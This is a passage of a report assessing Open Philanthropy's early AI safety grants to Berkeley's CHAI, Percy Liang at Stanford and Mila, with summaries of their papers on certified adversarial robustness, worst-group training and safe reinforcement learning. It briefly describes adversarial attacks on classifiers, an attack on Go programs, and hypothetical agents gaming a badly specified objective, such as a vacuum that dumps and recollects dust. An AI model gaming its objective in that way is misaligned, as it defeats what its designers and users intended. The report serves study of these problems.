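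Shah is a better example of the centre's influence. He began his doctorate in the theory of programming languages, switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. He then started a weekly newsletter summarising new alignment research, which had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020. Gleave and Toyer began their doctorates in 2017 and 2018, after the centre had opened. The Berkeley committee that admits AI students, which included several CHAI professors, also saw more applicants name CHAI in their statements. Those professors had a stake in seeing such an increase, but a record six new doctoral students did join in the autumn of 2020.

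Eleven of the 18 went to companies or specialist organisations, where they may do useful safety research but will not normally supervise doctorates. The four professors matter more for a funder that wanted the field to keep training new researchers. Russell thought Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk focused on the dangers of misaligned AI. Sadigh's student at Stanford, Erdem Bıyık, finished his doctorate in 2022, spent a year as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell advised at MIT, began a doctorate at CHAI in 2024.

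The internships have also been a way into the field. Beth Barnes was in the first group of interns in 2017 and later founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Chan now works there. Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li all went from internships to doctorates at CHAI. Alex Turner was an intern and then a research fellow before he joined Google DeepMind. CHAI selects interns who already care about the subject, so it doesn't deserve all the credit for their careers. But an internship lets a student from Amsterdam or Toronto work with an alignment researcher before committing five years to a doctorate.

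CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online, and to more than 200 in 2023. A little over half of the 2020 participants told CHAI that the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. That share is surprisingly high for a meeting of a few days, but CHAI chose guests largely on the recommendation of earlier ones. Guests chosen this way are more open to CHAI's message than AI researchers in general, and more likely to give their hosts a favorable answer.

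### Russell's book and his policy work

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued for machines that are unsure what people want. He wanted to inform the public without sensationalism, and the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Forbes* all named it one of the best books of the year. He also wanted to persuade AI researchers that safety was a central problem of their own subject. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Publishers choose favourable endorsements, but Pearl went beyond praise by saying the book had changed his mind.

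The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook may reach more future researchers. It describes the risks of fixed objectives and includes most of the technical material from the assistance-game papers. Students who would never read a popular book on AI risk can now encounter the argument in an ordinary course, although an instructor can easily skip those chapters.

In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual series on BBC radio. He has also campaigned for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control, and made a short film on the subject, *Slaughterbots* (2017). These weapons are a different problem from alignment, but Russell argued that governments that can't restrict them will find it harder to restrict other dangerous AI systems.

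He met with governments much more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first five months of 2023 he met officials at 10 Downing Street, the US State Department and the French finance ministry, as well as the staff of several US senators. He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

It is hard to tell how much these meetings changed, and two of CHAI's claims look too generous. Russell's 2023 report called his involvement "instrumental" in having the European Union's AI Act treat recommender systems as "high-risk". The European Parliament adopted a version that did so for very large social media platforms, but the final law of 2024 left those systems out. The same report describes a brief that Stray and others wrote for the US Supreme Court, in a case about whether platforms are liable for what their algorithms recommend. They argued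 that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it used. Lawyers cited the brief in oral argument, and CHAI presented the outcome as agreement that making platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong approach. But the Court declined to rule on the law that protects platforms, so the brief's influence on the decision is doubtful.

Russell also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. CHAI had brought researchers together for years, mostly by inviting them to a retreat in California. An association can give them a permanent organisation that does not depend on one university or grant.

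### What outsiders thought

Donors could get independent advice from a few sources. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CHAI as one of four organisations in its report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to EA Forum. A reviewer who writes as Larks surveyed the research of AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to help donors choose between them. In *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared this role to GiveWell's role for charities. Founders Pledge and Larks both wrote for people who already wanted to reduce the risks of AI, so their reviews were more useful for choosing between safety organisations than for deciding whether the whole effort was worthwhile.

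If CHAI kept spending about $3 million a year, its estimated budget for 2019, then 54 papers in 18 months cost about $83,000 each, roughly the price of one doctoral student for a year. That seems reasonable for research of this kind, but the total includes papers by professors whom CHAI did not pay, so the papers that depended on its money cost more. The average also gives equal weight to the attack on Go programs and a minor workshop paper.

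A more serious criticism is that the main research programme has moved slowly. Russell planned to rebuild many branches of AI for machines with uncertain objectives. He wrote in 2020 that AI researchers were unlikely to give up fixed objectives until they saw convincing evidence that this approach could replace them in practice, and he suggested personal assistants, household robots and financial advisers as possible demonstrations. The companies that build language models have since produced very capable assistants by other methods, mainly training on human ratings. By Russell's own standard, his approach has not yet replaced fixed objectives.

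CHAI's defenders can reply that the companies' success does not show that the companies' methods are safe. Russell argued in 2023 that every kind of deep learning system, including language models, has severe weaknesses and fails unpredictably, and the Go result supports him. He wanted proof that a system would work across a wide range of situations, not just signs that it seemed to work. His argument is a good reason to continue the research, but it gives little reason to expect companies to adopt it soon, because nobody has yet shown how to prove this for a system as large as a modern language model.

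### The centre in 2025 and 2026

CHAI is still active. It invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, held in June 2026 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). Its central claim has changed little in ten years. In *Our Research*, CHAI still describes its purpose as rebuilding AI on "provably beneficial principles" and argues that nobody knows how to write down "be good for humanity" as an objective.

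The work has moved closer to current systems. One intern has been testing whether agents based on language models will hand over control when they are likely to fail, a practical version of the question behind the off-switch game. Ben Plaut, a postdoc, studies how models deal with unfamiliar inputs. Others track AI legislation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended assistance games to much larger problems. The faculty has also broadened, and two of the newer Berkeley professors on CHAI's list, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work mainly on health, inequality and human behaviour.

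The centre may have stopped growing. In September 2026 CHAI listed 20 doctoral students, down from about 25 in 2020. Seven of the 20 started in 2019 or 2020 and would normally have finished by then, so the true number may be nearer 13. Only one began in 2025, although the list may not yet include students who arrived in autumn 2026. The same page lists 13 interns, but several of their entries date from 2024 or earlier.

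CHAI has also become harder to assess from outside. CHAI's *News* links to only one annual report, for May 2022 to May 2023. The earlier reports listed papers, graduates and meetings that donors and critics could check. CHAI appears to have published nothing comparable for the last three years of its second large grant.

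## Stanford, 2017: Percy Liang and reliable machine learning

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, studies machine learning and programs that work with human language. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $25,000 planning grant so that he could spend significant time taking part in its investigation of a possible larger grant, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. The larger grant came in May and provided $1,337,600 from July 2017 to July 2021.

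According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work, and the grant would also support about three graduate students. It averaged $334,400 a year, about 30% of Berkeley's annual average. Open Philanthropy was paying for part of an existing laboratory, and Liang could spend the rest of his research time as he liked.

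### Four topics and an open agenda

Open Philanthropy asked Liang which problems he wanted to work on and why. He planned to start with some of these topics:

- Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input on purpose to make a system fail.
- Verified implementation, which means proving that a program really carries out the mathematics its designers had in mind. A learning system with a bug in its code may still learn, only less well, so the bug can go unnoticed.
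- Knowing what a model does not know. If a system gives many answers and claims to be 90% sure of each, about 90% of them should be right.
- Instruction in natural language. People would explain goals and rewards in a dialogue, and the system would have to cope with vague or incomplete instructions.

The last topic is closest to the Berkeley centre's research because it concerns how a machine learns what someone wants. The other three concern whether a system works reliably once it has a task.

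Liang thought he could make progress on these topics and confirm it with experiments. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though he accepted that this would be much harder to check. The case for the grant depends heavily on the assumption that these principles will carry over to advanced AI. Engineers make a similar assumption when they test a model bridge in a wind tunnel, but they know how forces change with size. Nobody has a comparable rule for predicting whether a safeguard that works on a program that reads digits will work on a system that can make plans.

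Open Philanthropy recorded some disagreements with Liang about which problems and approaches were most promising, but did not describe those disagreements. Two technical advisors reviewed his proposal and recommended the grant, though they disagreed with him, and with each other, about parts of it. The staff attributed the disagreements largely to differing intuitions and could easily imagine coming to agree with Liang. He had already persuaded Dewey, who had been sceptical, that one line of research was probably useful.

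The staff therefore left the agenda open. They planned to discuss the disagreements over time with Liang, the advisors, other grantees and AI research organisations. Besides the usual check-ins every six months, they would talk informally about once a month if both sides had time. Leaving the agenda open makes sense if the professor judges research better than the funder does, but it gives the funder little protection against relabelled work. Open Philanthropy relied instead on its judgement of Liang, and was "highly confident" that he shared its interests and values.

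The advisors' review may not have been fully independent. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three technical advisors Karnofsky named in 2016, was at Stanford and wrote papers with Liang. Open Philanthropy did not name the two advisors who reviewed the proposal, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was one of them.

### Proving that no attack will work

Image classifiers can make absurd mistakes when someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences, and other researchers kept breaking them, in one case within five days. A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried to prove that no attack up to a certain size could succeed, including attacks nobody had invented yet.

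Let f(x) be the score a classifier gives to a wrong label for image x, minus the score it gives to the right label. The classifier is correct when f(x) is negative, and an attacker tries to make it positive. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. In the simplest kind of classifier, each pixel affects f through a fixed weight, so the worst the attacker can do is

f(x) + ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

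For example, suppose an image has three pixels, the classifier's weights are 2, −1 and 3, and f(x) = −0.5. If ε is 0.1, the attacker can raise f by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which makes it positive, so the attack works. If ε is 0.05, the attacker can raise f only to −0.2, so no attack can succeed.

A neural network is harder to analyse because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The gradient, ∇f, gives the rate at which f changes with each pixel, and it takes the place of the weights. Some earlier defences had made the gradient small at the training images, but it could still be steep a short distance away. Raghunathan and colleagues used the steepest gradient anywhere in the region the attacker could reach:

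f(after any attack) ≤ f(x) + ε × max ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of those rates.

Finding this maximum exactly would take far too long. For networks with one hidden layer, the researchers used a technique called semidefinite relaxation to replace it with an easier problem. The easier problem's maximum is never smaller than the true one, but it may be larger because it allows combinations that no real image could produce. If even this maximum is negative, the image has a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the limit will change the network's answer. An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the estimate may be too high.

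The certificates were too weak to be meaningful on ordinary networks, so the researchers included the estimate in the training objective. They tested the resulting network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. It misread 4.2% of unaltered test images. With ε at 0.1, a tenth of the way from black to white, they proved that no attack could raise the error rate above 35%. A strong attack raised it to about 16%, so the true worst case was between those figures.

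The paper's authors did at least some of the work during the grant, but the paper names no funder, and nothing else in it shows that the grant paid for the work. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed a similar method at about the same time, and theirs already extended to deeper networks. Certified defences would therefore probably have appeared around then without the Stanford paper.

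The next paper has a clearer link to Open Philanthropy, as it acknowledges partial support from its award and from the Future of Life Institute. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended the method to networks with any number of layers. Each unit in these networks receives a number x and outputs z, which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The researchers rewrote this rule as the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0, the last of which forces z to equal 0 or x. This lets the method consider many units together, whereas a common alternative treats each one separately and allows combinations that could never occur.

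The new method reduced the guaranteed limit for the earlier network from 35% to 20%. It also proved a limit of 18% for a four-layer network that had been trained without regard to certificates. For that network, the alternative method could prove no limit below 100%, which is no guarantee. But the new method took about 25 minutes per image on an ordinary four-core processor, so the 1,000 test images would take more than 17 days on one such machine. Raghunathan and colleagues also acknowledged that many successful attacks make visible changes to images or reword a text without altering its meaning, and that researchers had no good mathematical description of such attacks.

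Liang's group then turned to text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take if an attacker replaced words in a text. This is fast, but the ranges can be much too wide. If a is between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but a method that treats the two numbers as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors multiply from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that these ranges were too loose to use on BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by today's standards. The 2022 paper's method certified about 91% of reviews in one dataset and 76% in another. This is a real advance, but certifying a system that sorts reviews is still a long way from certifying one that writes software.

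### Training for the worst-performing group

A system can also fail on ordinary inputs if they are rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied this problem with photographs of birds. They pasted waterbirds mostly onto pictures of water and landbirds mostly onto pictures of land. A network can then classify most of the pictures correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a network that got all 56 wrong and the rest right would still score 98.8%.

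Training normally minimizes the average error across all the data. Sagawa and colleagues divided the data into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimized the average error of whichever group was doing worst. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with large errors, so those groups have more influence on the next adjustment of the network.

At first this did not help much. Large networks can memorize their training data, and once a network makes no training errors, the worst group's training error and the average are both zero. The network may have learned a general rule for common cases but memorized the rare ones, which does not help it classify new pictures. In one test, networks had to recognize hair colour in a set of celebrity faces, where blond men were the rarest group. Accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% whether the network was trained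 to reduce the average error or the worst group's error.

The remedy was to make memorizing harder, either by penalizing large weights or by stopping training early. The network then made some errors on the training examples, so it mattered which group they fell on. With these changes and some further tuning, the new method did much better in the worst group and slightly worse on average. The table shows accuracy on new examples. In the third task, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

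| Task | Normal training, average | Normal training, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

A simpler remedy, showing the network the rare groups more often, worked nearly as well on birds but slightly reduced the worst group's accuracy on sentence pairs.

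This is the clearest case of a result the grant helped produce. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues wrote that an Open Philanthropy award funded the work, with further money from the Toyota Research Institute. The work also made use of the grant's open agenda, since rare groups were not among Liang's topics in 2017. But the two lead authors, Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh, had fellowships from Stanford and Facebook, so they might have been able to work on the problem without the grant.

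The method needs someone to list the groups before training. A hospital might know that its scanner model affects its images and still miss some other pattern the network has picked up. Koh, Sagawa and others later released WILDS (2021), a collection of datasets with real changes in conditions, such as images coming from a new hospital. Researchers could use it to test whether such methods work outside artificial examples like the birds.

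### Questions without an answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed another of the 2017 topics. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question had an answer in an accompanying paragraph, so a program could score well by picking the most likely-looking phrase without checking whether it answered the question.

For SQuAD 2.0, the researchers paid people to write 53,775 questions that readers could not answer from the paragraphs. Each paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one question was about the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it and soon afterwards mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a careless reader might give as the answer.

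The programs in the test estimated the probability that a question had no answer and gave no answer when that probability was high enough. The best one scored 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original dataset. A program that never gave an answer would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting phrases the question writers had identified.

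Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for this result, since Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged funding from Facebook and a National Science Foundation fellowship. The work took place during the grant period and closely fits the grant's agenda, which suggests that Liang could find other money for at least one of his four topics.

Programs passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 within two years, but the test measures only whether a program can recognize that a paragraph doesn't answer a question. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticizes earlier work for treating all unanswerable questions alike. A program should ask what the person means when a question is vague, and point out when a company's privacy policy leaves out something it ought to cover. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) tests language models on 1,032 questions that three analysts agreed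 nobody could answer. A model cannot identify these by comparing a question with a paragraph, so it needs some way to recognize the limits of human knowledge as well as its own.

### The renewal and the move to evaluation

The first grant ended in July 2021. Open Philanthropy then recommended $1,500,000 over three years for Liang's research on AI safety and alignment, again hoping to speed up technical progress and bring in younger researchers. The renewal dates from November 2021, according to a later grant description. It averaged $500,000 a year, about 50% more than the first grant's annual average.

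By then Liang was also leading Stanford's new Center for Research on Foundation Models. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The centre's first major publication, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), lists three funders for the centre as of July 2022: Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation. Open Philanthropy is not among them, so its support for Liang's research is not evidence that it funded the centre.

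The centre's best-known project is HELM, a set of tests it introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Many earlier benchmarks reported little more than accuracy. HELM began with seven kinds of measurement and 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language. Two of the measurements, robustness and calibration, came directly from the interests Liang had described in 2017. The others were accuracy, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and measurement, and listed important tests that were still missing.

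Open Philanthropy gave HELM a separate $250,000 for one additional engineer. That is its only confirmed contribution to the project, although the renewal may have paid for some of Liang's time on it. Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,937,000 for another project Liang led, a test of how well language-model agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can do cybersecurity work. The grant was slightly larger than his two general research grants combined. He won it through a call for proposals on a subject the funder had chosen, and it paid him to measure a particular danger, whereas the 2017 grant had left his research agenda open.

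### Was this alignment research?

A robust machine can still have the wrong objective. A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dust and collects it again might do so reliably in every house and on every kind of carpet, and a robustness certificate like Stanford's would not reveal the problem.

But robustness matters to alignment when a machine has to learn its objective, because the learned objective may have blind spots like those of the Go programs. Some alignment researchers have used related methods for this reason. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, proposed the project in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), for which contractors spent many months writing examples meant to fool a system. He also provided the initial support for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), an attempt to prove how well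 a model performs by studying its internal workings. The Alignment Research Center paid for that project. The acknowledgements in these two papers do not mention Liang or his grant, so the papers support his judgement that the topics were relevant, but not a claim that his group's work led to either paper.

The Stanford methods also depend on designers foreseeing the kind of failure, a limit that would matter more in advanced systems. The certificates cover only pixel changes within a fixed size, and worst-group training protects only the groups that someone has listed. The Berkeley researchers were trying to deal with cases the designer had never thought about, like the unexpected lava.

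*Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), a paper from the Computing Community Consortium, argues that robustness helps make systems safe and is often easier to achieve than safety itself, because safety is more subjective and demanding. This gives engineers a good reason to work on robustness, but it is a weaker reason for a philanthropist looking for neglected problems, since companies and government agencies also want reliable systems and can pay for the research.

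The charge that the grant paid for ordinary machine learning under a new name is therefore largely right about the content of the work. Liang already worked on reliable machine learning, Kolter and Wong were pursuing the same kind of guarantee, and Facebook paid for SQuAD 2.0. The papers on certificates and rare groups also justify the work mainly by its nearer-term uses, such as self-driving cars and medical images. But Open Philanthropy did not hide this. Its grant page reports Liang's view that the work would clarify how existing research on reliability relates to the risks of advanced AI, and that this could lead more and better researchers to work on those risks.

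There is little evidence that the grant drew students into the field. Steinhardt later received his own grant as a Berkeley professor, but he had been advising Open Philanthropy before Liang's grant began, so it did not draw him in. Aditi Raghunathan is a more likely example, since she worked on certificates with Liang and then won an Open Philanthropy fellowship, though she might have taken up the subject anyway. The renewal is indirect evidence, because the staff had said they would consider how well Liang's programme brought students into the field before deciding whether to continue. They were presumably satisfied, but they have not published how many students there were or where they went.

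## Montreal, 2017: Yoshua Bengio's institute

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal is one of the founders of deep learning, for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila, which Bengio led at the time. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. The other $800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, McGill professors who were associate members of the institute.

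### Paying a laboratory that already had money

Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Pineau and Precup estimated they could use $200,000 a year between them. Open Philanthropy granted both amounts. The total of $600,000 a year was nearly twice what Liang received at Stanford and a little over half of Berkeley's annual average.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought the institute was already "fairly well-funded" and had limited use for more money. They were mainly interested in the people who passed through it. Their technical advisors believed that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or companies. Any who learned about AI safety in Montreal could take that knowledge with them. The staff also hoped that Bengio would encourage his laboratory to join the safety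 research community and that its members would come to future workshops.

A rich laboratory is also where a grant can most easily free up other money without changing the research. Open Philanthropy asked Bengio how much he could use for safety research in particular, which gave some protection but relied on his word. The grant was also small for the institute. At $60,000 per student, $600,000 a year would have supported ten students, or about 2% of the 450 people counted in Mila's *Annual report 2018* (2020).

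As with the Stanford grant, the researchers could change direction. Bengio had presented several possible projects, but Open Philanthropy wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with its advisors and other grantees. The advisors thought parts of his plan were quite likely to be valuable and had reservations about others, but Open Philanthropy did not describe those reservations. The staff were not especially worried, since they expected researchers in a new field to disagree, and they would have considered the grant worthwhile even if Bengio had kept exactly to the projects he proposed.

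The conditions for renewal were stricter. Open Philanthropy planned to decide in 2020, and said it would probably renew if the research was going well and the two sides better understood each other's views of its value. It would probably not renew if Bengio was spending half or more of the money on directions it did not find particularly promising. Bengio therefore had a lot of freedom under this grant, but a reason to stay close to the funder's interests if he wanted another.

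### What the researchers published

The clearest published result came from Precup's group at McGill. *Safe Option-Critic* (2018) thanks Open Philanthropy "for funding this work". Its agents learn "options", short routines such as walking to the next doorway, and then learn when to use each one. An agent predicts how much reward will follow from a choice and compares the prediction with what happens. The difference, δ, tends to be large where outcomes vary a lot, so the researchers subtracted a penalty of ψ × δ² for the agent's starting choice, where ψ sets how cautious the agent should be.

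They first tried this in a simulated building with four rooms and a patch of ice. Reaching the goal earned 50 points and ordinary floor earned zero. Each step onto the ice earned a random amount between −15 and 15, averaging zero, so an agent that maximized only average reward had no reason to avoid it. The ice rewards have a variance of 75, so with ψ at 0.05, the penalty makes a first step onto the ice about 3.75 points worse than a step onto the floor. The cautious agent learned to walk around the ice.

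The group then tested the method on three Atari video games. The table shows average scores over 100 games after training.

| Caution (ψ) | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

A little caution raised the best score in every game, although Q*bert scores varied so much from one playthrough to the next that the gain there could easily be luck. Too much caution made the Q*bert agent almost useless. The best amount of caution also differed between games, so designers would have to find it by trial and error, which is a problem if the errors are dangerous.

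The method treats safety as predictability. A robot vacuum cleaner that always tips out its dust and collects it again gets the reward it expects, so δ is close to zero and the penalty does not discourage this behavior. The method can help an agent avoid gambles, but it cannot correct a badly specified objective. *Safe option-critic* (2021), the journal version, kept this idea of safety.

Another paper that Precup co-wrote is closer to alignment. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) supposes that nobody has given the agent a reliable reward function, but that it can watch an expert. Many reward functions could explain what the expert does. The agent considers all those under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best possible, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

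max over π of [min over w in P of w · μ(π)].

Here π is a policy, and μ(π) records how much time it spends on each kind of ground, with later steps counting for less. Each w assigns a value to each kind of ground, and P is the set of all w that fit the expert's behaviour. This resembles the Berkeley robot that avoided lava, except that the evidence comes from a demonstration rather than an engineer's reward function.

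In one test, the expert moved around a small map with four kinds of ground. The agent then had to cross a larger map with a fifth kind, which it avoided completely. A second test used a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track, with unknown blocks to the left (blue) and right (yellow). After watching an expert steer away from the blue block, the agent avoided both. When it also watched an expert move towards the yellow block, it learned that the yellow block was harmless. More demonstrations can therefore reduce the excessive caution that would make the Berkeley robot avoid a pot of gold.

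The McGill researchers published more work on safe reinforcement learning in the grant's later years. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), from Pineau's group, deals with agents that must keep a running total, such as wear on a machine, below a limit. The agent estimates how much has probably accumulated already and how much is still to come, so it can check the limit at every step. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) returned to the approach of *Safe Option-Critic* but penalized variation in the agent's total reward. Both papers, like the one on expert guidance, appeared during the grant, but that alone does not show that the grant paid for them.

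There is less public information about Bengio's own group, although it received twice as much money. No safety paper from the group is known to credit the grant. Open Philanthropy planned to talk to Bengio after six months and then every year, and to publish notes if a conversation warranted it, but no such notes appear to be public. There is also no public list of the students the grant supported.

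### David Krueger and the question of renewal

David Krueger was the best-known safety researcher among the institute's students. He studied there under Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, he was rumoured to be one of the main people pressing for safety work in Montreal. The grant page does not mention him, but the rumour is plausible because he told the Future of Life Institute, in *David Krueger*, that he went into AI out of concern about the effects of advanced systems, especially the risk to humanity's survival.

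The grant therefore did not give Krueger his interest in safety, though it may have made it easier for him to pursue. His paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) is about systems that can make their own task easier by changing the people or data they deal with. Its acknowledgements thank the safety teams at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their comments, but not Open Philanthropy. He later became an assistant professor at Cambridge and then returned to Montreal as a professor. His profile from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, lists papers on reward functions that systems can exploit and on systems that learn the wrong goal from their training. Montreal did train a researcher who went on to teach alignment, as the funder had hoped.

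There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy renewed the safety grant when it ended. It later recommended grants of $237,931 to Mila and $210,552 to the Université de Montréal for a joint project on whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their interests could matter morally. Open Philanthropy described the Mila grant as following its 2017 support, although the subject was different.

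Open Philanthropy renewed its grants to Russell and Liang but not to Bengio, and it has not published an explanation. The other two renewals suggest that Bengio may have failed the renewal test, but the staff may also have decided that a rich institute did not need the money, or Bengio may not have asked for more.

### How Bengio changed his mind

In 2023 Bengio became one of the most prominent scientists to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that for most of his career he had wanted to understand the principles of intelligence and had not thought about how people might misuse the results. As AI became an industry, he paid more attention to its effects on society, but mostly to its benefits and to problems such as discrimination.

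Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. It made him more aware that people might lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and he understood the argument intellectually. But he still thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that, on balance, AI research was on a good path. "I thought it was a good thing that some people studied AI safety," he recalled, but he was content to continue his own research, which aimed to make deep learning systems reason deliberately.

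After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 reasoned even better, apparently without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might supply what such systems lacked, and he began to wonder how soon somebody would succeed. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

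The emotional change took longer. Bengio told TIME (*Yoshua Bengio*) that it was psychologically very hard to realise that work he had thought would be good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". In his own essay, he wrote that he often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild. He signed the open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

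### Can the 2017 grant claim any of the credit?

Bengio's essay does not mention the grant, but this proves little, since he may have thought it unimportant or of no interest to readers. His description of the years before 2023 is stronger evidence that the grant did not change his views. He was responsible for a large safety grant in that period, yet he recalled safety as something other people studied, and he says he began to read more about it only after ChatGPT. If the grant had changed his mind, there should have been some sign of it before the money ran out in about 2021.

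This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 account by Open Philanthropy's staff, who found "significant overlap" between Bengio's views on safety and their own. Perhaps both accounts are right, since someone can agree that a risk is real and worth studying but believe it is too distant to affect his own work. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio said he had been interested in the subject for about a decade, which would mean his interest began several years before the grant. The staff may have mistaken this interest for a stronger commitment.

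Hinton's case is also evidence against the grant as the explanation for Bengio's change of mind. Hinton began to give similar warnings in the spring of 2023, after seeing the same advances in language models, and he had not received one of Open Philanthropy's early university grants. The two men know each other well and may have influenced each other, but Hinton's example shows that a leading researcher could change his mind at that time without such a grant.

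One indirect way Open Philanthropy might have helped was through Russell's book, since it was paying for much of Russell's centre while he wrote it. But Bengio read the book before publication, so he cannot have found it through the later publicity grant, and by his own account it did not change his overall view.

The grant may also have influenced Bengio through the people around him. By 2023 he had students and former students who knew the alignment literature, and being able to ask them questions could have helped him learn it faster. His essay thanks Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the Oxford paper on inferring the preferences of irrational people. The 2017 grant may have helped to keep safety researchers at the institute, but Krueger's interest in safety came first, and there is no evidence that the grant paid for either man. The grant may have made Bengio's later move into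 safety research slightly easier, but the evidence supports no more than that, and the progress of AI explains the move far better.

### The safety report and LawZero

In November 2023 the British government asked Bengio to lead a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* compares the plan to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The plan became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. According to Bengio's website, more than 100 independent experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations contributed to the 2026 edition. Such a group might have been slower to trust a chair who had spent his whole career warning about AI.

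Open Philanthropy funded Mila again in 2024, granting $2,000,000 over two years for research on AI safety. That was $1 million a year, two-thirds more than the annual rate of the 2017 grant. By then, Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, publicly considered AI safety an urgent problem.

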